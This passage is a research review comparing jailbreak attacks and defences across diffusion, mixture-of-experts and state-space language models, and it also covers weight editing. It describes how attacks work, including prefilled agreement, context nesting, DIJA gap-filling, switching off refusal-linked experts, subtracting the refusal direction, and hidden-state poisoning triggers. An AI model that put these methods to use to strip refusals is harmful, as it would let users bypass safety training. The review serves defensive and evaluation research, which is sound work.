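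The experiments also measure safety unreliably. In the formal definition, an answer is safe if all its tokens come from a safe vocabulary, but the experiments use a keyword test, which counts an answer as safe if it contains at least one phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". By this test, harmful instructions with a warning that they are illegal count as safe, and meaningless text counts as unsafe. The errors can be large. For PAIR, an established attack that rewrites requests automatically, the keyword test gave a success rate of 66% on LLaDA, while a language-model judge gave 18%.

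He and colleagues found that the measured distance fell during denoising under GCG. Some of that drop may only reflect the text taking shape, because an early draft is often too incomplete to contain a whole refusal phrase. The drop also doesn't mean that the risk is falling, because for a given prompt, the probability of an unsafe final answer is the same at the start as when averaged over all possible half-finished answers at step 10.

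For two attacks, the distance hardly fell on LLaDA-1.5. One was ReNeLLM, an established black-box attack, and the other was context nesting, which He and colleagues developed from part of it. They estimated each $\alpha_t$ as the ratio of the distances at successive steps, and found that the product was close to 1 for these attacks and well below 1 for the others. They suggest that this helps explain why the two attacks work. However, the intermediate distances cancel:

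$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{D(x_{t-1})}{D(x_t)} = \frac{D(x_0)}{D(x_T)}$$

If nearly all the earliest drafts count as unsafe, $D(x_T)$ is about 1 and the product roughly equals the share of finished answers without a refusal phrase. A product close to 1 then means only that the attack worked, which was already known.

The results for other models are a further problem. He and colleagues report that the distance fell steadily on the original LLaDA under all four attacks they plotted, including ReNeLLM. On LLaDA-1.5 the distance stayed high, yet ReNeLLM succeeded about as often, 64% of the time compared with 63% on LLaDA.

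### Early decisions still matter

Wang and colleagues provide a better test because they tracked which predictions the models kept. On harmful requests, typical refusal words appeared mostly within the first 8% of denoising steps. They then put a short phrase of agreement into LLaDA's answer before denoising began. When the phrase was near the start of the answer, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.29% to 93.93%, so later steps evidently didn't undo its effect. When the phrase was three quarters of the way through, the share was still 29.71%.

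An early refusal had the opposite effect: a version of LLaDA without safety training gave unsafe answers to 86.26% of the requests, but only 7.67% when a refusal was in place near the start. In a separate test, the researchers made models keep a refusal word at a chosen step if they were already predicting it. This helped most in the first few steps and had little effect after about step 16 to 32.

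Attackers can't always put text into the answer. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only write prompts. Its version of this kind of attack succeeded on 11.67% of requests to LLaDA, compared with 13.89% for plain requests. The difference in access may explain why this result is so far from that of Wang and colleagues, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can put text into its answer.

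Wang and colleagues also examined LLaDA's unsafe answers. In 98% of them, a refusal word had been the top prediction somewhere near the start of the answer, but the model kept one in only 4.1%. In safe answers, a refusal word had been the top prediction in 100% and the model kept one in 98%. Refusal signals lasted about 21 steps in safe answers and seven in unsafe ones. The figures for Dream were similar, but its list of refusal words included "really" and "information", so some of the signals may not have been refusals.

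Later denoising steps can change a tentative agreement into a refusal or the reverse, so denoising doesn't seem to filter out harm steadily. The first tokens a model keeps still strongly influence the answer, but they aren't necessarily its first words.

### Attacks that suit diffusion models

He and colleagues compared several attacks on JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the success rates for two of their models.

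| Attack | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (established) | 16% | 5% |
| PAIR (established) | 16% | 8% |
| ReNeLLM (established) | 64% | 11% |
| Context nesting | 87% | 33% |
| DIJA (specific to diffusion) | 82% | 90% |

Context nesting hides a harmful request inside a larger task that looks harmless, which undermines the assumption that the model will recognise the request. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals. LLaDA-1.5 resisted context nesting only 13% of the time, but how much resistance it lost depends on which established attack is the baseline. It resisted PAIR 84% of the time, which makes the relative loss 85%. It resisted ReNeLLM only 36% of the time, which makes the relative loss 64%.

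ReNeLLM's developers wrote it for autoregressive models, so its context nesting may not exploit anything specific to diffusion. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIJA, an attack that does, to test the assumption that a model controls its whole answer. Diffusion models can fill gaps in existing text, but the surrounding text may leave no room for a refusal. Dream looked like the safest model in the table until the attack changed from ReNeLLM to DIJA, when it lost 89% of its resistance.

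He and colleagues class DIJA as white-box because it requires control over how the model fills the gaps. That requirement is an obstacle when the target is a hosted model that accepts only ordinary prompts, but not when the attacker has downloaded the model's weights.

They also tried context nesting on Gemini Diffusion, a proprietary model from Google, and got unsafe answers to 5 of 10 requests. As far as they knew, this was the first successful jailbreak of a proprietary diffusion language model. They had to enter the requests by hand, and with only 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Without results for established attacks on the same model, it is also impossible to tell whether it was resistant to begin with.

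Attackers can use even jailbreaks that fail on diffusion models. In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took jailbreaks that had worked on autoregressive models and transferred their results to four diffusion models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the AutoDAN attack succeeded between 0.8% and 12.5% of the time when applied directly, and between 56.5% and 76.5% of the time when transferred. On LLaDA-1.5, the more effective of two versions removed 73% of the model's resistance.

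The attack shows that a jailbreak can still threaten a new model even if its prompt doesn't transfer. However, it requires a harmful answer from another model, so its success partly depends on how well the diffusion model can reconstruct that answer. An attacker who already has the answer may not gain much from a second version. The result is better evidence that the diffusion model's refusals are easy to bypass than that the attack makes new harmful information available.

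### Were these models unusually resistant in the first place?

Wen and colleagues tested four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones against established attacks and concluded that the two kinds were about equally resistant. In an appendix, they describe the diffusion models as comparable or slightly better against plain harmful requests. A paper by He and colleagues cites this work to support the view that established attacks are much less effective on diffusion models, which is a stronger claim than Wen and colleagues make.

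For GCG on LLaDA-1.5, Wen and colleagues measured 15% on JailbreakBench, almost the same as the 16% from He and colleagues, but 28.3% on HarmBench. The two teams disagree mainly about the comparison with autoregressive models and about the cause. Wen and colleagues credit safety training, while He and colleagues credit the denoising process.

The differences among diffusion models favour safety training as the explanation for their resistance. In the JailbreakBench tests by Wen and colleagues, MMaDA complied with 33% of plain harmful requests and Dream with none. GCG succeeded 38.5% of the time on MMaDA and 5.2% on Dream. Masked denoising can't be enough to make a model resistant, since all these models use it, but it could still help a model that has had good safety training. Testing this would require a diffusion model and an autoregressive model with the same data and safety training,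 which neither team had.

Another useful test would be to vary the number of denoising steps in a single model. If each step removes some of the risk, more steps should make the model safer. He and colleagues varied the steps for context nesting and found that the attack kept working, but testing attacks that usually fail would be more informative.

Even the basic finding that established attacks do badly depends on who does the testing. Four teams have tested PAIR on LLaDA and Dream.

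| Study | Judge | Plain requests, LLaDA | PAIR, LLaDA | PAIR, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| Gan and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 11% | 14% | 1% |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | WildGuard | 13.9% | 100% | 96.1% |

The first three studies used JailbreakBench, while Hazimeh and colleagues took their plain requests from HarmBench. The difference in benchmarks can't explain most of the gap, because Wen and colleagues also tested PAIR on HarmBench, and it succeeded only 43.6% of the time on LLaDA and 1.5% on Dream. WildGuard doesn't seem too strict in general, since it labeled none of Dream's answers to plain requests as harmful. It might still misclassify answers to rewritten requests, or Hazimeh and colleagues might have run a stronger version of PAIR. If their figures are right, LLaDA and Dream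 had almost no resistance to PAIR, so a new attack had little robustness to erode.

Most of the HarmBench figures for older attacks in the paper by Gan and colleagues are identical to those from Wen and colleagues, so they don't add independent evidence. Gan and colleagues' JailbreakBench results differ from earlier ones, with ReNeLLM succeeding 74% of the time on Dream, compared with 11% to 12% in the two earlier studies. I expect a change of judge explains some of this difference, but no one has scored the same answers with all four judges.

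### Defences and how well they hold up

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) built the best-known defence, *DiffuGuard*, around the importance of early steps. They noticed that LLaDA can predict a refusal at one position and agreement at another in the same step. Standard decoding keeps the most confident predictions, which may be the harmful ones. Choosing predictions at random instead lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 23.95% to 20.65%, but also lowered LLaDA's accuracy on a mathematics test from 74.68% to 63.91%.

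DiffuGuard therefore adds randomness mainly in the early steps. It also compares the model's internal state on the full prompt with its state on the original harmful request alone. If the two differ too much, it masks part of the first block again and has the model rewrite it. Across four models and six kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 47.9% to 27.8%. The paper's headline figure of 14.7% comes from combining DiffuGuard with Self-reminder, an older defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt.

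Hazimeh and colleagues later tested DiffuGuard on LLaDA against a different set of attacks, and it lowered the average attack success rate only from 63.29% to 46.09%. Self-reminder alone lowered it to 28.41%. The two groups' results differ especially widely for the DIJA attack on Dream. Li and colleagues reported that DiffuGuard cut the success rate from 99.23% to 6.94%, while Hazimeh and colleagues found that it fell from 94.29% to 90.29%.

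One possible reason for DiffuGuard's poor results in the later test is that the defender couldn't separate the original request from the rest of the prompt, which DiffuGuard's comparison requires. When Li and colleagues removed the comparison and rewriting stage, DIJA succeeded 98.08% of the time on LLaDA, so nearly all the protection against DIJA came from that stage.

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler change to decoding, which makes the model keep a refusal word if it stays sufficiently probable for three early steps in a row. On the HarmBench version of DIJA, this cut the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 34% on LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.75% on Dream, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. These gains are modest. Because DIJA predates the defence, the test also doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the rule could do.

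Wen and colleagues instead fine-tuned LLaDA to refuse DIJA's prompts, using about 10,000 examples. DIJA's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 81% to 25%. The model got slightly worse at some ordinary tasks, including difficult science questions, where its score fell from 32.4 to 27.5. But the researchers used DIJA to make the training examples, so the result shows that LLaDA can learn to refuse a known attack, but not how it would handle a different one.

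The strongest published results come from ReFuse, a detector developed by Hazimeh and colleagues. A diffusion model has internal activations for every position in the answer before it has written a word. ReFuse uses one simple classifier on the activations for the prompt and another on those for the masked answer, and combines their scores:

$$s = \lambda\, p_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{answer}}$$

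The system refuses if $s$ reaches a threshold. The threshold and the weight $\lambda$ come from a separate set of examples. On LLaDA, the average attack success rate over nine tests fell from 63.29% to 3.31%. The answer classifier was particularly useful against DIJA, which succeeded 63.43% of the time against the prompt classifier alone and 8.57% against both classifiers together. Here the architecture helps the defender, because an autoregressive model has no activations for words it hasn't written yet.

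ReFuse has weaknesses even without an adaptive attacker. On Dream, ReNeLLM still succeeded 87.22% of the time. LLaDA also refused 15.56% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 12.22%.

Hazimeh and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, a version of PAIR that could see the detector's score. After nine rounds, it had succeeded on 11.11% of the harmful goals, compared with 0.56% for ordinary PAIR, and its success rate was still rising. The adaptive attacker had more tries per goal, so seeing the score may not explain the whole difference. The researchers didn't test white-box attacks that use the classifiers' gradients.

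Of all these defences, only fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so anyone who downloads LLaDA or Dream can leave out the others.

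## Do mixture-of-experts and state-space language models resist jailbreaks?

Some mixture-of-experts models resist older jailbreaks and others hardly do, so routing tokens to experts doesn't seem to give much protection by itself. There is almost no evidence on whether state-space language models resist jailbreaks, but one study found that text in a prompt can make them lose information they read earlier.

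### How expert routing works

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more parameters without more computation per token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts, and the router picks eight of them per token.

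Let $x$ be the vector for one token. The router multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ and turns the results into probabilities, one per expert:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

It keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, and the layer's output is a weighted sum over that set:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} w_i(x)\, e_i(x)$$

Here $e_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Its weight $w_i(x)$ is either $p_i(x)$ or $p_i(x)$ rescaled so that the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1.

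Suppose $k=2$ and three experts have probabilities of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. After rescaling, the first two get weights of 0.56 and 0.44, and the third contributes nothing. A tiny change to the input could put the third expert ahead of the second, and the output would jump. The gradient doesn't capture this jump because it only describes changes that leave the same experts selected.

*RouteHijack* (Xu, Belguith and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why GCG, a gradient-based attack that targets a reply's opening words, should do badly on these models. The paper adds that GCG influences the choice of experts only indirectly, and that a model may agree at first and then refuse a few words later. Such late refusals are a problem for GCG on dense models too.

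Their measurements suggest that the gradients weren't the main obstacle. Across seven models, GCG cut its loss to 4.5% of the starting value on average but succeeded on only 21.9% of requests. A low loss was therefore a poor guide to whether a model would comply. GCG's success rate was still rising when the test ended, so a longer attack might have done better.

### Were these models resistant to begin with?

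Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made an early claim of robustness in *MoE-RBench*. They compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones and found them 2.41% more accurate on average on "adversarial" test sets. But these were fixed sets of reasoning questions, some of which people had written to fool earlier models, and nobody attacked the models being compared. The paired models also used similar numbers of parameters per token, so the mixture-of-experts models had more in total. The two kinds did about equally well on harmful requests.

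*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts version of the diffusion model LLaDA refused 99% of plain harmful requests, while three dense diffusion models refused 60% to 80%. The paper calls the mixture-of-experts model the most strongly aligned in the comparison, so safety training could account for the whole difference.

For autoregressive models, the best evidence comes from the RouteHijack team and from Fei, He and colleagues (2026), in *MISROUTER*. Each team ran GCG and then its own routing-aware attack. Both had white-box access, took harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set and used Llama Guard 3 as the main judge. The RouteHijack team also had people check doubtful cases. The table gives success rates for the five model families that both teams tested, though the exact versions may differ.

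| Model | GCG, Xu, Belguith and colleagues | RouteHijack | GCG, Fei and colleagues | Misrouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 6.2% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 32.3% | 75.1% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen1.5 | 21.1% | 87.2% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% | 89.1% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

The two GCG columns agree on Qwen3 but on little else. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third set of results, from five models and a different test set. GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time when any harmful reply counted, but only 0.8% when the reply also had to be coherent and useful. A low success rate for GCG on these models may therefore depend on how the tester ran it and who judged the replies.

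Resistance to other established attacks seems to depend on the individual model. Fei and colleagues tried three older attacks that reword the request. These succeeded 58.3% to 63.3% of the time on Mixtral, a 2023 model, but at most 3.3% of the time on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both models route tokens to experts, so routing can't explain the difference. Better safety training in the newer model is a more likely reason, but neither team tested a dense model with matching training.

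Researchers have had little time to gather evidence on the newer models. *GateBreaker* (December 2025), which presents another attack on expert routing, described GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3 as new to the safety literature, to its authors' knowledge.

### Attacks that take routing into account

The RouteHijack attack undermines the assumption that the router will keep sending harmful requests to the experts most active during refusals. Across seven models, it succeeded 69.3% of the time on average, compared with 21.9% for GCG. Without any attack, the models complied with 7.1% of the requests.

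The attacker needs a model's weights to prepare the attack, but only ordinary prompts to use it. Xu, Belguith and colleagues prepared it on one model and tested it on related models, such as versions that other developers had fine-tuned. Across five such pairs, the success rate rose from 27.7% without the attack to 61.2% with it. An attack prepared on an open-weight model can therefore also work on models built from that model.

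It is less clear that routing explains RouteHijack's success. One part of the attack discourages refusal words directly, and without it the average success rate dropped to 29.1%, only about seven points above GCG. The researchers didn't test that part alone, so it's unknown how much the routing parts add to it.

Their results for Hunyuan, a model from Tencent, also raise doubts. The attack succeeded 72.2% of the time, even though it made the model slightly more likely to choose refusal-linked experts at the end of the prompt. Xu, Belguith and colleagues suggest that the routing shifted later, after the model had started to comply. In that case, the shift may have resulted from compliance rather than caused it.

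Misrouter, which also steers the choice of experts through the prompt, improved on GCG much less than RouteHijack did. Across the five models in the table, the average success rate rose from about 35% with GCG to 43% with Misrouter, a 13% relative loss of resistance, compared with 60% for RouteHijack on the same models. On Mixtral, the older rewording attacks succeeded much more often than Misrouter.

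Fei and colleagues also attacked six hosted services, using attacks prepared on related open-weight models. They report that combining Misrouter with FFA, an older rewording attack, raised average success to 39.7%, from an average of 20.8% across four older attacks. But FFA alone succeeded about 35% of the time, so steering the routing added roughly five points. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-4o mini, one of the six targets, is a mixture-of-experts model.

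An attacker who runs the model can interfere with the experts directly. In *Large Language Lobotomy*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) switched off experts linked to refusal while the model was running, which raised average attack success on eight models from 7.3% to 70.4%. Half of their requests came from StrongREJECT. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies, and the researchers removed gibberish by hand.

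The unaltered models complied with 7.3% of plain harmful requests. That rate was not measured under an established attack, so it can't be the baseline for calculating what share of their resistance the models lost.

The 70.4% also depends on repeated tries, in which the attack switched off more and more experts until the model complied or its replies stopped making sense. When te Lintelo and colleagues switched off a fixed share of the refusal-linked experts all at once, the best average was 27.5%. The choice of experts did matter, because switching off the same number at random gave only 16.9%.

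### Where does refusal sit?

te Lintelo and colleagues and the RouteHijack team think that refusal depends on a small group of experts that the router selects when a request is harmful. The evidence for this varies a lot by model. Pangu-Pro-MoE, from Huawei, reached its highest attack success rate with 8.7% of its experts switched off. Mixtral needed 47.7%, which is hardly a small group.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the router selects experts mostly by topic, and that refusal happens inside the experts that would handle that topic anyway. They tested this in three ways.

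First, they fed models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the eight most-used experts in each layer. On GPT-OSS, an average of 7.92 of the eight were the same in both cases, compared with 5.34 for refusals of two different requests. On Qwen3, the two averages were much closer, at 7.18 and 6.71.

Second, they added text to harmless requests, which made the models refuse them. The top eight experts for coding tasks hardly changed, with an overlap of 7.04 out of eight, and those for translation tasks changed even less. The overlap between coding and translation tasks with the same added text was only 2.93.

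The third test compared the routing of harmful requests with that of harmless rewrites on the same topic. The measured difference was 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs of requests. That difference could come from the harmful intent or from other changes made in the rewriting. For example, one rewrite turned a request about breaking up a marriage into one about courting someone, which isn't quite the same topic.

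*RARE* (2026) reports the same pattern, but its tests are so similar to those of Zhang and colleagues that it adds less support than a different kind of experiment would.

These averages could hide a small group of decisive experts. Qwen3 has 48 layers, so the comparison covers 384 expert slots, and an average overlap of 7.18 per layer means that about 39 of them changed. RouteHijack also compared refusals with compliant answers to the same requests. On a DeepSeek model, most experts were about equally active in both, but some differed by more than 15 percentage points, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. The disagreement is about whether those few experts cause the refusal, because some of them may only process wording common in refusals.

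Another RouteHijack result supports part of the topic explanation. The attack succeeded only 30.5% of the time when it identified refusal-linked experts by comparing different prompts, but 69.3% of the time when it compared different answers to the same prompt. Comparing prompts probably picked up many experts that respond to a prompt's subject.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, take a position between the two. They subtracted the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that largely controls whether it refuses, from a whole layer's output. This made three mixture-of-experts models comply with 65% to 95% of 100 JailbreakBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o. They then repeated the test with a direction calculated from a single expert's output.

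The single-expert version was on average 78% as effective as the whole-layer version when the researchers could choose the expert from anywhere in the model. It was 54% as effective when they had to use the layer and token position that had worked best for the whole-layer version. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through the model, and that routing statistics don't reliably show which experts matter. However, an expert's input carries information from earlier layers, so a refusal signal in its output may have come from one of those layers.

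### What each view predicts for defence

If a few experts control refusal, developers could train the model to spread refusal over more of them, or monitor the router for unusual choices. Xu, Belguith and colleagues suggest both defenses but did not test them. If refusal instead happens inside the experts that handle each topic, an attack could leave the routing unchanged, so monitoring the router would miss it. Developers would then have to make all of those experts refuse reliably and somehow protect their weights.

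SafeMoE, an existing defence, is a partial test of the topic view because it keeps the routing of harmful requests stable while someone fine-tunes the model. Zhang and colleagues tested it against their own attack, which changes the weights of selected experts. SafeMoE reduced the attack's average success on three models from 61.2% to 46.2%, so most of the attack's effect survived, as the topic view predicts.

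Fei and colleagues tried two defences against Misrouter on Qwen1.5. The first gave extra safety training to the experts that harmful requests rarely activated, and it cut the attack's success rate on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, from 96% to 30%. The second made the router favour refusal-linked experts and cut the rate to 44%. Fei and colleagues call both effects limited, which seems harsh for the first, since it cut the success rate by about two thirds. Training more experts worked better than adjusting the router, which also fits the topic view, though results from one model aren't enough to confirm it.

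### How a state-space model remembers

A transformer can look back at any earlier token in its context through attention. A state-space language model such as Mamba has only a running summary, the hidden state $h$, which it updates with each token $x_t$ much as the vision versions do with each patch:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$$

$\bar{A}_t$ controls how much of the old state survives, and it depends on the token through the step size $\Delta_t$.

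If the state is a single number and $A=-1$, a token with a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, and a token with a step size of 2 keeps 13.5%. After six tokens with a step size of 2, about six millionths of the original value is left, and the model can't reread the earlier text.

*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) presents this kind of recurrence as a strength because small disturbances to the input don't grow over time. Its experiments tested reduced numerical precision and fine-tuning, not attacks. But the multiplication that shrinks old errors also shrinks old information, so this stability doesn't protect information the model has already processed.

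### Hidden-state poisoning

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies triggers, which are short pieces of text that make a model lose earlier information. The attack exploits the model's reliance on its hidden state to preserve whatever it needs later.

Each model received the abstract of a scientific paper, a trigger, six other abstracts, and then true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result. The table shows results for prompts without any warning or reminder, with 120 random draws of abstracts for each trigger. The attacker needed no access to the model's internals.

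| Model | Design | Score without a trigger | Average over seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, tuned to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Mostly Mamba layers with some attention, tuned to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba's score fell by 62%, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from about 62% to 55%. The drop is small in absolute terms but unlikely to be due to chance, since five of the seven triggers produced a statistically significant fall.

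The comparison with transformers is less convincing. Pythia is the closest match, with the same size and training data as Mamba, but it was already scoring close to chance, so its score could barely fall. SmolLM3 started well above chance and its score did not fall much, but it had been instruction-tuned and Mamba hadn't. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size, so they argue from the mechanism instead. The update equation supports their argument, since a transformer has no single state for new text to overwrite.

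Jamba's results show that attention can make up for the weakness, at least against these triggers. Le Mercier and colleagues also used an automated search to find a stronger trigger, which contained a special token. It reduced both Jamba and Pythia to chance-level performance, but three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. The researchers acknowledge that this trigger probably exploits more than the hidden state, so it isn't good evidence of a flaw specific to state-space models.

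They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Adding text similar to the triggers raised the attack's score on Jamba from 0.490 to 0.743. The score rose from 0.403 to 0.510 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer and fell from 0.272 to 0.165 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The added text combined several older techniques, one of which alone raised the score by 46% on both Jamba and the larger Llama, so the problem may not be particular to Jamba. The combined text lowered the larger Llama's score because a different technique made that model less likely to follow the hidden instruction.

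The newer Mamba-2 was less affected by the seven original triggers, and some of them raised its low score. Triggers found by a search aimed at Mamba-2 then reduced its score to chance level. Its initial resistance was mostly due to a poor match between the attack and the model, as with the older attacks on diffusion models.

The design may also help defenders. In Mamba, the size of the activations in one middle layer just after the trigger almost perfectly predicted how badly the model would perform. Le Mercier and colleagues used such signals to build a detector for poisoned documents. In a test on résumés, its F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3%, and 91.6% on triggers with an unfamiliar structure.

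### The missing jailbreak comparison

None of these experiments measured whether a state-space model refuses harmful requests. Le Mercier and colleagues found no earlier work on prompt-level attacks against state-space language models, and there seems to be no published comparison of established jailbreaks on a state-space model and a similar transformer. A fair comparison would need two models with the same training data and safety training. Mamba and Pythia are unsuitable because neither has been fine-tuned.

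If a developer puts safety rules at the start of a prompt, a hidden-state poisoning trigger could plausibly make the model forget them. Le Mercier and colleagues warn of this but don't test it. Poisoning wouldn't necessarily remove refusal that comes from training, because that is stored in the weights, which a prompt can't overwrite.

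## Does a new architecture protect the weights from editing?

A new architecture can make existing weight edits less effective, but edits adapted to the new design have usually recovered most of that effectiveness. Edits that change single facts worked on the state-space model Mamba with little adaptation, while mixture-of-experts models needed new methods. Some newer models also keep more of their refusals after an edit than their predecessors did, but the studies so far don't establish whether architecture is the reason.

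### How to change one fact

Changing a fact is a good way to see how a weight edit works, because the result is harmless and easy to check. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which can, for example, make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle.

They first looked for the part of the model that recalls such facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, statements in which noise obscured the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored internal activations one at a time. Restoring one in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers contributed much more at that position than attention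 (6.6 points against 1.6).

A feed-forward layer ends in a matrix $W$, which ROME treats as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is a vector of activations that represents the subject, and the value $Wk$ is what the layer passes on in response. To move the Space Needle, the editor needs the tower's key $k_*$ and a new value $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Paris". It gets the key by averaging activations over texts that end with the subject's name, and it finds the value by gradient descent. The new matrix is

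$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$, so the layer now returns the new value. The added matrix is a column times a row, which is what "rank one" means.

The effect on other facts depends on how similar their keys are to $k_*$. In the simple case where $C$ is the identity matrix and every key has length 1, the output for another key $k$ shifts by $(k_*^\top k)(v_* - Wk_*)$. The output doesn't change for a key at right angles to $k_*$, and it shifts by a tenth of the full change for a key whose dot product with $k_*$ is 0.1. In the real formula, $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many keys share.

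Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert into a model. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's three main scores were 100.0 for efficacy (the new answer is more probable than the old one for the original wording), 96.4 for generalisation (the same is true when the question is rephrased) and 75.4 for specificity (similar subjects keep their correct answers). The harmonic mean was 89.2, compared with 66.9 for the best rival. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter transformer, ROME's mean was 91.5.

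All this assumes that the fact is stored in a feed-forward layer near the middle of the model. The edit could plausibly fail on an architecture without such layers.

### Facts in a state-space model

Mamba has neither feed-forward layers nor attention. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested whether ROME would work on it anyway. Each Mamba block produces its output $o$ from two streams:

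$$o = W_o\,(s \odot g)$$

Here $s$ comes from the part of the block that updates the hidden state, $g$ comes from a gate that controls how much of $s$ gets through, and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element. Two more matrices, $W_a$ and $W_g$, feed the state update and the gate, so an editor has three candidate matrices to edit in every layer.

Restoring activations one at a time revealed much the same pattern as in transformers. Early and middle layers mattered at the end of the subject's name, and late layers mattered at the end of the prompt. But no component specialised in the effect at the subject the way feed-forward layers do in a transformer. The gate seemed the closest match because its effect, though weak, was concentrated there.

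"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" applied the ROME editing method to each of three matrices in every layer of Mamba-2.8B, using 2,000 CounterFact records. Editing any one of the three gave high scores across a range of early to middle layers.

| Matrix | Where editing worked less well |
|---|---|
| $W_a$ (feeds the state update) | Edits in early layers generalised poorly to rephrased questions |
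| $W_g$ (feeds the gate) | Efficacy and generalisation dropped suddenly in some middle layers, and scores fell after about layer 43 |
| $W_o$ (output) | Best overall, but scores fell after about layer 43 |

The output matrix was thus a more reliable target than the gate, although the analogy with transformers had suggested the gate. An editor who relied on the analogy alone might have blamed the architecture for some of the failures. Trying the other matrices corrected the mistake without changing the editing formula.

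Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that predicting text from left to right leads models to recall facts at the end of the subject's name, whatever their architecture. The end of the name is the first point at which the model has enough text to identify the subject. If they're right, diffusion language models would be a harder test for ROME than Mamba was, because they can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it.

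### Why mixture-of-experts models needed new editors

In a mixture-of-experts model, the memory that ROME edits is split among many experts. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems this creates for older editing methods.

One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Editing all 128 experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B separately takes 128 times as much work as editing one. Solving for all the changes together takes far more. If each expert's keys have 1,000 entries, it requires inverting a matrix with 128,000 rows, which takes about two million times as much work as inverting the matrix for one expert.

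The layer's output is also a weighted sum of its experts' outputs. If the router gives an expert a weight of 0.2 for a particular question, the editor has to shift that expert's output by five times the change they want in the layer's output. If a rephrased question gives the expert a weight of only 0.1, the layer's output shifts by half the intended amount, and if the router doesn't pick that expert, it doesn't shift.

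The most awkward problem is that an edit in one layer changes the input to the routers in later layers. They may then select different experts, even for questions unrelated to the edited fact.

MoEEdit handles this by restricting each expert's change to directions that a set of unrelated prompts hardly uses. If $P_n$ is the projection onto those directions for expert $n$, the editor makes the change

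$$\Delta_n = \hat{\Delta}_n P_n$$

For a key $k$ from the unrelated prompts, $P_n k$ is close to zero, so the expert's output barely changes and later routers receive almost the same input as before. To avoid the enormous matrix, the editor chooses $\hat{\Delta}_n$ for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and goes through the experts several times.

Each method in the MoEEdit tests made 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 50. UnKE is an editor designed for dense models. The last column is an ordinary average.

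| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, unedited | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 | 73.4 |
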